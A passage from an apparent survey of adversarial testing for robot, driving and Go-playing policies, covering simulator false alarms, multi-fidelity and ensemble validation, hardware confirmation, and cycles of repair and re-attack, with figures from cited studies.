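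The challenger also need not visit the 100 scenarios equally. It receives the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure, so it learns to cause whichever is easier. Many physics simulators let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart. If a hard landing drives a simulated foot deep into the floor, the force can throw the whole robot into the air. A challenger that learns to trigger this can reliably make the robot fall, and it may never find the five real failures, which could depend on a precise sequence of small pushes.

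Searching for the worst case favours scenarios whose danger the simulator overestimates, even when its errors are small and random. Suppose the simulator gives every scenario a danger score equal to its true danger plus an error. True danger is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which the error contributes a fifth. Because both variables are normal, error also makes up a fifth of any given score on average. The table shows the effect of running many scenarios and keeping the one with the highest score.

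| Scenario kept | Average score | Average true danger | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest of 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| Highest of 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The simulator overstates the danger of the highest-scoring scenario, even though it doesn't on average overstate the danger of one picked at random. This happens because a scenario can score high either by being dangerous or by having a large error that raises its score, and the overstatement grows as the search gets longer. If the policy fails only when true danger exceeds 4.5, the highest-scoring of a million scenarios would look like a clear failure but would be a false alarm more often than not.

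The longer search in this example still finds a more dangerous scenario. But the outcome can be much worse if the simulator is badly wrong in particular situations, because the search can then raise the score by moving further into those situations.

Neither random testing nor a challenger can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce, no matter how long the search in that simulator runs. But a long search that finds nothing looks like stronger evidence of safety than a short random test, so it can give testers more false confidence.

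### When longer searching gives worse plans

Some simulators are neural networks that have learned from recordings to predict what follows from an action. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how such a network's errors affect a long search. The paper studies planning rather than testing, so the search looks for actions that reach a goal instead of disturbances that make a policy fail. But the planner selects actions using the network's predictions, just as a challenger selects disturbances using the simulator's results.

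The networks are latent world models, which predict an abstract summary of the next camera image instead of the image itself. Given a picture of the goal, the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. The remaining distance is the predicted cost. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences in each iteration and then shifting its sampling towards the 30 with the lowest predicted cost.

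In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. For 148 problems, Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every iteration in an ordinary simulator, which served as ground truth.

| Iterations of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 iterations of the standard search, but the true cost began to rise after the eleventh. For many problems, the planner found a working plan and then replaced it with one that didn't work but had a lower cost according to the network. By iteration 30, it no longer had a working plan for 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

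To see what the planner was selecting, Tian and colleagues ran 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their predicted costs with their true costs. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two plans was, on average, 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it was only 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference was due to the network's error.

The researchers traced the error to the training data, in which the images showed the agent moving two units per unit of action but the stored positions showed it moving one. The network learned both and predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they really did. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The network's error on ordinary held-out data was normal, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. After the researchers corrected the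 positions and trained the network further, 82% of the final plans succeeded.

The network's predicted cost was nearly as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked, and on Wall it distinguished them about as well as guessing would. A tester who sees a convincing failure in a learned simulator may likewise be unable to tell from the simulator's output whether the failure is real.

Long searches don't always end this way. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of network, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. The harm depends on whether the search can reach an error in the network. These results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for testing, because the researchers compared one simulation with another and didn't attack a target policy.

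### How many simulated failures happen on real machines

To measure precision and recall, testers must repeat simulated tests on the real machine, including some that passed. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) does this with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each camera image into a speed and a turning rate. The disturbance consists of up to ten round patches of noise that together cover less than 10% of the image.

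An evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best patches found so far, produced 600 sets of patches. The researchers ran them all in simulation and picked 60 to try on the real robot, 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that hadn't. Each of those 60 sets had one real run and two simulated runs, and the researchers compared each simulated run with the real one, giving 120 comparisons.

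| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 failures in the simulator, 58 also occurred on the real robot, a precision of 0.95, so a simulated failure was a good reason to expect a real one. The simulator predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 0.67. A pass in the simulator was weak evidence that the real robot would stay on the track, since it left the track in almost half of the comparisons in which the simulated robot stayed on.

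This search looked for patches that changed the network's steering as much as possible across 51 recorded images, and the simulator was used only afterwards, to check the results. The high precision is therefore consistent with the argument that searches select simulator errors. A search guided by simulated crashes would have had more opportunity to exploit faulty physics.

The attacks were also strong. The robot left the track with 43 of the 60 sets (the table counts each real result twice), so a simulator that always predicted failure would have had a precision of 0.72.

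Some of the missed failures may have little to do with the simulator's accuracy. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. The simulated robot also failed under a different rule, when its centre was too far from the middle of the track, while the real one failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and its camera could no longer see the line. Sohail and colleagues chose different tracks to see whether the attacks would work on more than one layout, but this makes it impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from simulated physics or camera images.

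The patches that caused failures quickly in simulation also tended to do so on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two failure times. The correlation is strong enough to help decide which tests to run first on hardware, but too weak to predict when a given run will fail.

Researchers simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car, then repeated a selection of the safe and unsafe cases on a real track. Only 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, though one of them ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and none led to a collision.

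| | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| LeoRover with noise patches | 95% | 47% |
| Car with a crossing pedestrian | 62.5% | 6.7% |

The car's simulator gave more false alarms, and the robot's missed more failures. Both percentages for the car are uncertain because they could come from as few as 8 unsafe cases and 15 safe ones. The ANYmal attack that destabilised both the simulated and the real robot is encouraging as well, but the experiment tested only one attack at two strengths, so it can't give a rate.

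### Engineers who worry little about the gap

Engineers who test navigation can be less worried about the reality gap. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted a search tool for ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal. The tool moves, turns and resizes obstacles such as boxes and walls to bring the simulated robot as close to them as possible. After the company had used it for six months, eight of its engineers answered a survey. Half had marginal concern about the gap and half had none, for an average of 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant no concern.

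They had some grounds for this. Whether a robot can get through a narrowing corridor depends largely on shapes and distances, which a simulator can represent well. The engineers also recognised the simulated failures from real robots, and the tool had already produced every real failure that one of them had seen. Their remaining worries were noise in the robot's perception, moving objects, and the simulated obstacles, which were cubes and cylinders and so simpler than those on real industrial sites. Some still wanted to repeat tests in the real world.

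The survey measures opinion, and only three of the eight engineers had used the tool themselves. Field tests of the company's released software also revealed two new types of failure, and the developers then asked for simulated tests that targeted them. The simulator may already have been able to reproduce these failures, in which case the earlier search missed them because it had not tried the right scenarios. That is a different problem from the reality gap, but both can leave real failures undetected.

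Developers in other areas have been less satisfied. In November 2019, Afzal and colleagues surveyed 82 people who work on many kinds of robot. Twenty-eight had decided against using simulation for some project, and 15 of them said it wasn't realistic or accurate enough. The two surveys used different questions and covered people with different robots, and the ANYbotics engineers were judging one tool for one task, so the results don't show that the gap has since closed.

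### Why these figures can't be pooled

Precision and recall depend on how the testers chose which cases to repeat, so an average of the results is not a reliable general estimate of how far to trust a simulated failure.

Sohail and colleagues took half of their 60 sets from those that failed in simulation, but in a typical run of their search, 70% of sets failed in simulation. If that share held for all 600 sets, and 95% of the sets that failed in simulation would also fail on the robot, along with 47% of the rest, then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 of all sets would fail in both, and 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.806 would fail on the robot. The simulator's recall would then be 82% instead of 67%. This difference comes only from how the sets were selected, because the robot, the simulator and the patches are the same in both calculations.

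The experiments also count different events and test different parts of the gap between simulation and reality. "Unsafe" in the pedestrian tests includes cases without a collision, whereas the LeoRover had to leave its track to count as a failure. Noise in a camera image tests whether the simulated robot responds as the real one does, but not how well a simulator models a push or a pedestrian's decision to step into the road, so an average over such tests wouldn't describe any particular machine.

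A larger body of comparable measurements would help, but the driving literature doesn't yet contain one. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure the reality gap in tests of automated driving or try to reduce it. They recorded what each study measured:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
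| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No measure reported | 23 |

Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measures of more than one of perception, behaviour, dynamics and safety. The rest can't show whether, for instance, a difference in image quality changes how the car drives, or whether a difference in driving changes a test's outcome. Even the 61 may not establish such a link, since measuring two differences doesn't show that one causes the other.

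Even studies that measure safety outcomes don't always compare verdicts. Of the 34 that measured these outcomes, 26 reported collision rates, and only 8 reported pass/fail results or how often the automation disengaged. Collision rates can match even if the simulated and real cars crash in entirely different scenarios. In the worked example, a simulator that showed 10 failures, all false, would match the real failure rate exactly but have a precision of zero.

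## Searching when the simulator cannot be trusted

If testers doubt their simulator, they can check the failures found in it using another simulator, recordings or the machine itself. These checks usually take more resources per episode than the original search. Most of the methods below therefore search mainly where episodes take few resources, and reserve the more demanding episodes for the failures that matter.

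### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the real system. A low-fidelity driving simulator might treat cars as moving rectangles and give the policy their exact positions. A high-fidelity one also computes tyre forces and sensor readings, which can make it too slow for a challenger that needs tens of thousands of steps.

In multi-fidelity reinforcement learning, the challenger moves between a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one that takes more compute. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022), the challenger counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and after enough tries it treats the result as known. It starts in the low-fidelity simulator and moves to the high-fidelity one after ten known actions in a row. If it then keeps reaching situations that are not known in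 either simulator, it returns to the low-fidelity one to explore them.

The challenger transfers what it learns between the fast simulator and the slow one in both directions. When it moves to the slow simulator, it keeps the fast simulator's estimates of how much reward each action will earn, provided that the two simulators agree to within a margin set by the testers. When it moves back, it replaces the fast simulator's results with any it has learned in the slow one. At the end, it discards every failure that the slow simulator can't reproduce.

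Beard and Baheri tested this method on a grid of 16 squares, where the challenger tries to block or catch an agent on its way to a goal. In the high-fidelity simulator, some squares are puddles, and a move out of a puddle succeeds only 20% of the time. The low-fidelity simulator leaves out this effect. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a challenger that used only the high-fidelity simulator. The advantage disappeared once both had learned the game. The method has to count tries in every state, so it can't be applied directly to a walking robot, whose joint angles vary continuously.

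### Starting near the end of a known failure

The backward algorithm also learns in a cheap simulator first, but it works with continuous motion. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, use it as follows:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the same disturbances in the expensive simulator and store the state at every step.
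3. Start new episodes ten steps before the end of this replay, and train a challenger from there until it causes a failure.
4. Move the starting point back four steps and train again, repeating this until the episodes begin at the original start.

The backward algorithm starts ten steps, or one second, before the original collision, when the pedestrian is already close to the car and many disturbances will cause a crash. The challenger therefore soon has failures to learn from. The starting point then moves back four steps at a time, and each time the challenger has to learn only what to do in the new steps. It also tries random variations, so the failure doesn't have to happen in exactly the same way in both simulators.

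If the challenger can't cause a failure within a set amount of training, the method moves the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, it rejects the failure as a false alarm. This usually takes little compute, because episodes that start near the end are short.

Koren and colleagues tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They made the low-fidelity simulator differ from the high-fidelity one in four ways and counted the high-fidelity steps needed to find a failure.

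| What the cheap simulator simplified | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 25,600 |
| All quantities rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | 100,000 |

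In the first three cases, the challenger could also keep the network it had trained in the low-fidelity simulator. This cut the number of steps in the high-fidelity simulator to 34%, 6.1% and 6.1% of what the direct search needed. But in other trials, a challenger that kept its network found no failure, while one that started from scratch did. The researchers recommend trying the old network first and starting from scratch if it fails.

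The time saved depends on how much faster the fast simulator is than the slow one. In the third case, 112,000 fast steps saved 26,200 slow ones, so the method saves time only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as a slow one. Industrial simulators are easily slow enough to meet this condition. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the backward algorithm found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

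The method favours failures that resemble those in the low-fidelity simulator, so it can miss failures that appear only in the high-fidelity one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want one likely and instructive failure, but they warn that this bias could cause the total failure rate to be seriously underestimated. Every case they report ended in a failure, so the results don't show how reliably the method tells false alarms from real failures. The tested driver was a simple car-following formula throughout, even in DriveSim.

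### Keeping only failures that recur in several simulators

The same test can pass in one simulator and fail in another of similar quality. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran a lane-keeping network on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

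MultiSim runs every test in two simulators during an evolutionary search, which varies the angles and lengths of the road's segments. The search favours roads that are unlike earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators, with similar results. A road counts as a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both.

The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times each in the third simulator. They called a failure valid if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in each simulator separately and compares the results afterwards, and 47% for searching in a single simulator.

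Part of this gain follows from the definition of a valid failure, because a failure from MultiSim has already happened in two of the three simulators, while a failure from a single simulator still has to recur in both of the others. The best pair of simulators changed with the policy, so a tester with a new policy can't know in advance which pair to choose. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping network and 98% for another, but only about 25% for a third. For that third network, 80% were valid with BeamNG and Udacity.

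A second simulator helps more if its mistakes differ from the first one's. In the earlier example of a million scenarios, the policy fails in 10 of them in reality, and the simulator shows 5 of these failures along with 95 false alarms. Suppose a second simulator has the same error rates, and testers keep only the failures that both show.

| | Real failures kept | False alarms kept | Share that are real |
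|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Two simulators with independent errors | 2.5 | 0.01 | 99.6% |
| Two simulators that share 10 false alarms | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |

If the simulators' errors are independent, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but if the simulators share even 10 of the 95 false alarms, most of the remaining failures are false. In both cases, the testers also lose half of the real failures they had found.

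Simulators often share errors. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a failure that occurs in both may come from this simplification. Of the three simulators, only BeamNG models a car body that can bend. If a real failure depends on bending, only BeamNG can show it, and the ensemble will discard it.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when the simulators would disagree. It mostly predicted disagreement for roads between those the car clearly passed and those it clearly failed. An ensemble therefore tends to keep obvious failures and lose borderline ones, and the borderline failures may matter most for a policy that rarely fails.

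Running a second simulator also takes work. The team needed two computers to pair BeamNG with Udacity, because BeamNG required Windows and Udacity wouldn't run on their Windows machine. The experiment didn't use a real car, so a "valid" failure is one that occurs in three simulators, which makes it a good candidate for a real test.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real runs

A small number of hardware runs can reveal errors that all the simulators share. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) looked for real failures that their simulator had missed. They simulated 900 starting conditions at many noise levels and marked those where the policy failed. They then ran the real machine under conditions that were safe in simulation, choosing ones that were spread out and took the machine through a wide range of states.

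The researchers trained a Gaussian process on the results. This statistical model estimates the risk at an untested point from the results at nearby points. In each further hardware run, they tested a condition that the model predicted to be safe and that was as far as possible from the conditions already tested. Each run either supported the prediction or revealed a new failure, and the researchers then updated the model with the result.

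They tried this with 20 hardware runs on a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block and 30 on a small racing car following a curved path. They then checked the predictions against 20 random hardware runs on each machine.

| | Simulation only | Simulation and hardware runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, real failures predicted | 11% | 89% |
| Robot arm, real passes predicted | 91% | 82% |
| Racing car, real failures predicted | 36% | 100% |
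| Racing car, real passes predicted | 100% | 100% |

The improvement from 11% to 89% applies only to the runs that failed. The arm's percentages imply that 9 of the 20 test runs failed, so the simulator predicted 11 of the 20 outcomes correctly and the corrected model predicted 17. The corrected model predicted 8 of the 9 failures, but with so few failures, its true success rate on failures could be from about 52% to nearly 100%.

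The arm's simulator modeled a disc pushing a block but not the arm itself, which couldn't reach every position the policy commanded. The car's simulator left out sideways slip, so it greatly overestimated the speed at which the car would fail. An engineer who knew about these omissions could have fixed the simulators directly, so the hardware runs are more useful when nobody knows what is missing.

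The correction can find missed failures, but it does little to remove false alarms. All the chosen hardware runs took place where the simulator or the model predicted a pass, and the method assumes that simulated failures are real.

The method also varied only two numbers for each machine, either the block's position in two directions or the car's speed and path width. Twenty runs cover a two-dimensional space fairly well, but covering ten dimensions at the same spacing would take 20⁵, or 3.2 million, runs. A sequence of pushes has far more than ten dimensions, so this method can't replace a challenger that chooses a new disturbance at every step.

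### Simulators that learn from video

Some world models predict camera images, unlike the latent models described earlier. To test a policy, testers give the model a real starting image. The frozen policy chooses its actions, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, which is especially helpful for soft objects and liquids, since conventional simulators handle them badly.

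In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the images from four cameras on a two-armed robot. The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The adapted model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm one policy's performance more than a new background or extra toys on the table.

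The team then used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The robot behaved the same way when the team recreated these scenes with real props, so a learned simulator can find real failures. But the team gives examples and doesn't say how many predicted failures didn't recur, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

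Other world models have predicted success rates well. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success over 12 combinations of policy and task. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies. But in that experiment the world model received action sequences chosen beforehand, so the policies never responded to the images it generated.

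Most recordings of robots show them succeeding, so a network trained on them may predict a successful lift when the real robot would miss its grasp. Wang and colleagues added failures to their training data by replaying successful simulated grasps with the gripper slightly off target. In a linear fit to their results, the predicted success rate for a policy that never succeeds in reality fell from 18% to 11% after this change.

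The other end of that line, where a policy always succeeds, matters more for rare failures. The predicted success rate there would be about 93%, so about 7% of episodes would be false alarms. If a policy's true failure rate is one in 10,000 episodes, false alarms would outnumber real failures by hundreds to one.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) used a similar remedy on a real robot arm. For a network trained only on successes, 90% of its predictions for failed actions looked like successes. Training on failures reduced this to 33%.

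An automated judge that labels the generated videos as successes or failures can add errors of its own. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested one on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. The judge marked six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes.

A world model can predict the right success rate and still be wrong about how the policy fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and with 400 runs of a real Unitree G1 humanoid. In a set of simulated two-armed tasks, they sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The world models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven, including the one that best predicted success rates,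 were also poor at predicting the stage of the task at which different policies fail.

Zhang and colleagues then made small changes to scenes, such as moving an object, that sharply lowered a policy's success rate. In 95.2% of comparisons on the two-armed tasks, the world models underestimated the drop in success rate. This is a serious weakness for adversarial testing, because a challenger looks for small changes that turn success into failure. *PlayWorld* (2026) provides some more encouraging evidence. Its world model learned from robots playing freely with objects, and its predicted mix of failures broadly matched the real one for several policies.

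**Searching inside a world model.** *StressDream* (2026) comes closest to running a challenger in a learned simulator. In both driving and manipulation, it steers the generated video towards a harmful outcome that testers describe in words. It is meant to find only outcomes that are plausible under the network. For example, it didn't show sweets spilling from a closed bag. But an outcome can be plausible under the network and still be impossible in reality, and a search can exploit this, as the experiments on planning in learned simulators showed.

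*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that good agreement on familiar policies may not hold for a controller that reaches new states or exploits an error in the network. It also describes OmniDreams, a compromise for driving in which a network generates only the sensor data and a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics. A challenger should then be unable to exploit learned physics, although it could still exploit errors in the images.

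The comparisons with real robots are also too small to provide much evidence about rare failures. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, and even 20 successes in a row would show only that the policy fails less than about 14% of the time. The Gemini Robotics Team's episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in its videos. For now, world models are better for comparing policies and finding possible hazards to test than for showing that a policy almost never fails.

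### Searching on the real machine

A search on the real machine has no reality gap, but few machines could survive a full one. The challengers that defeated the simulated humanoids each trained for 20 million steps. At 50 steps per second, that is 111 hours of continuous running. If each episode lasts ten seconds and someone needs a minute to reset the robot after each one, the search would take 32 days without a break. A challenger that wins half of its 40,000 episodes would make the robot fall 20,000 times.

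Damage can also spoil the results. A hard fall may bend a joint or shift a sensor, so the next episode tests an altered robot. A person can't reset a robot as exactly as a simulator can, which makes it harder to tell whether a disturbance caused the failure or the robot started in a worse position.

Testers can avoid some of the damage by stopping the run before the failure is complete, as the ANYmal team did when they caught their robot. They can also search for a milder event, such as a large tilt, but the robot may recover from it, which introduces a new kind of false alarm. In practice, a hardware search is limited to dozens of episodes, which is enough to vary a few parameters but not to train a challenger from scratch.

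A test can combine real and simulated parts. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real control computer receives simulated sensor data. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives among virtual traffic, as in the Michigan crash-rate tests. These tests include real computing delays or real tyres without endangering other road users. Small model cars are cheaper still, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from a scaled vehicle don't automatically apply to a full-size one.

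### From a simulated failure to a confirmed defect

A sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks and use the real machine last:

1. **Repeat the failure in the original simulator.** Testers should vary the random seed and change the disturbance slightly. A fall that disappears when a push changes by 1% is a poor candidate for a hardware test.
2. **Inspect the recording.** Bodies that overlap, impossible forces and objects that appear from nowhere all point to a simulator error. The disturbances should also lie within the range that the machine meets in service.
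3. **Check whether the policy could have avoided it.** Another policy that succeeds under the same disturbances is good evidence.
4. **Try another simulator.** It should use different physics software if possible. If the exact failure doesn't recur, the backward algorithm can search for a similar one nearby. A severe failure that appears in only one simulator should move down the list, not off it.
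5. **Add real components.** Running the real control computer against simulated inputs will show whether the failure depends on timing or on a simplified version of the software.
6. **Reproduce it on the machine.** Testers should begin with a weaker disturbance and physical protection, then increase the strength. They also need runs without the disturbance, to show that it caused the failure. A failure that occurs in half of all attempts has a 97% chance of appearing in five runs, but one that occurs in a tenth of attempts needs 29 runs for a 95% chance. A few clean runs therefore don't prove that the simulated failure was a false alarm.
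7. **Test some of the simulator's passes too.** A few hardware runs in conditions that the simulator rates as safe, spread as widely as possible, can reveal missed failures and show where the next search should look.

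## Repairing the policy and attacking it again

Developers can use the challenger that found a failure to repair the policy. The usual repair is fine-tuning, which continues training from the policy's existing weights instead of starting again. The full loop has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and train a challenger until it causes failures.
2. Freeze the challenger and fine-tune the policy in episodes that include its attacks.
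3. Freeze the repaired policy and train a new challenger against it. This is the re-attack.
4. If the new challenger succeeds, return to step 2.

A developer who stops after step 2 can only check that the old challenger no longer wins. This check is easy to pass because the policy has just trained against that challenger, and the challenger can't adapt.

A repaired policy can beat its old challenger and still be more exploitable than before, as rock-paper-scissors shows. The frozen player in the earlier example chose rock half the time, and a challenger that always played paper gained 0.3 per round. If we retrain the player against this challenger, it learns to play scissors every time and wins every round. But a new challenger can then win every round by playing rock, so the repair has raised the player's exploitability from 0.3 to 1.

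The old challenger, like any single challenger, can establish only a lower bound on the repaired policy's exploitability. Attacking the policy again with a new challenger tests whether its true exploitability is higher.

### A runner and a quadruped

Gleave and colleagues repaired the simulated runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying on the ground. They fine-tuned one copy against the challenger alone and another against either the challenger or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode.

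Both repairs cut the known challenger's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the copy that had trained only against the challenger could no longer cope with an ordinary blocker. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning changes weights that an old skill depends on, and if the new episodes never require that skill, nothing in training preserves it. The copy with mixed training kept most of its skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%.

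The researchers then trained a new challenger against each repaired runner. The new challengers won at least as often as the first one had before the repair. Like the first challenger, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first had never touched it. They could beat the original runner too, so this weakness existed before the repair, but the first search had found a different one.

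Shi and colleagues had more success with the competition policy for the four-legged ANYmal. They fine-tuned it in simulation with a 5% chance that the challenger's attacks would replace the usual random disturbances. The original attack had destabilised the robot with orientation errors of up to 3°. After the repair, further attacks failed even with errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, where a person applied extra disturbances. The repair did little harm to ordinary walking. On four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

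The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. The runner's opponent controlled a whole humanoid body, so it could mislead, block or trip the runner. ANYmal's challenger could make only small changes to a few quantities, so one challenger's attacks may cover a larger share of the possible ones. ANYmal's original policy also rarely failed.

The re-attacks also provide different kinds of evidence. A successful re-attack proves that a weakness remains, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. Shi and colleagues cite "a failed trial of reattack learning", and found elsewhere that each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. Their result is good evidence that the old weakness is gone and that any remaining one is harder to find, but it doesn't show that disturbances are generally easier to defend against than opponents.

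Their experiments with the simpler ANYmal policy show how narrow a repair can be. In one, the first challenger could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After fine-tuning, a new challenger that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the other side. In another, the policy was originally trained without sideways pushes. The first challenger toppled the robot to one side, and after the repair a second challenger toppled it to the other. A second round of fine-tuning made the robot steadier on both sides, although the researchers measured this with constant pushes, not with a third challenger.

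An engineer who understood the first failure would have tried the mirror image immediately. Developers can also build the symmetry into training. In their work on the Unitree G1 humanoid, Zhang and colleagues penalise the policy when it doesn't respond to mirror-image situations with mirror-image actions. This should help a repair on one side carry over to the other.

A repair can also be partly successful. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned another policy and then measured the smallest force limit at which a new challenger could topple it. The repaired policy still fell, but only under larger forces than before, an improvement that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. The gains were clearest on uneven ground.

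### Repeated repairs in Go

The longest series of repairs and re-attacks has been in Go. After Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo could lose to a challenger that captures a large ring of KataGo's stones, its developer began training it on such positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from handwritten examples, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original challenger.

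Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked this program again, along with two others. One was a version of KataGo that they had put through nine rounds of attack and repair. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They built it to test whether the weakness came from the convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large groups of stones.

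| Program | New challenger's method | Positions the program examines per move | Challenger's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
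| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the challenger capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the move. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. The version released in May still lost to an attack that used a larger ring.

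The nine-round experiment used far more attacks in training. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest challenger and the rest against itself, then fine-tuned the challenger against the repaired KataGo. With modest search, each repaired version soon won more than 95% of its games against the challenger it had trained against. It could usually beat all earlier challengers too, since its training data still included games from every previous round.

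Forgetting therefore can't explain why the final version was still vulnerable. The repairs didn't carry over to new variations of the same attack. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human player would find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular rings it had encountered without learning the general rule.

The long-ring challenger is the more independent test of the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original challenger that had not yet learned to use rings, and did not train it against any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. It still learned a form of the ring attack that worked when KataGo searched 512 positions but rarely worked at 4,096.

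The repairs did make attacks harder. Against the unrepaired KataGo, the original ring challenger had won 97% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness partly by the computing power needed to train a successful challenger. By this measure, nine rounds helped only when KataGo searched deeply. At 256 positions per move, the new challenger learned to beat the repaired program sooner than the original challenger had learned to beat the unrepaired one.

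The vision transformer's defeat shows that convolutional networks aren't the only cause of the weakness. Even without further training, the original ring challenger won 2.5% of its games against the new program. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

One proposal is to find attacks using less computing power, so that a program can train against many more of them. During the nine rounds, training the challengers took 18 times as much computing power as training the repairs. Another is to let the program keep learning while opponents attack it, but it would then no longer be the frozen policy that its testers had approved.

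### Training both sides from the start

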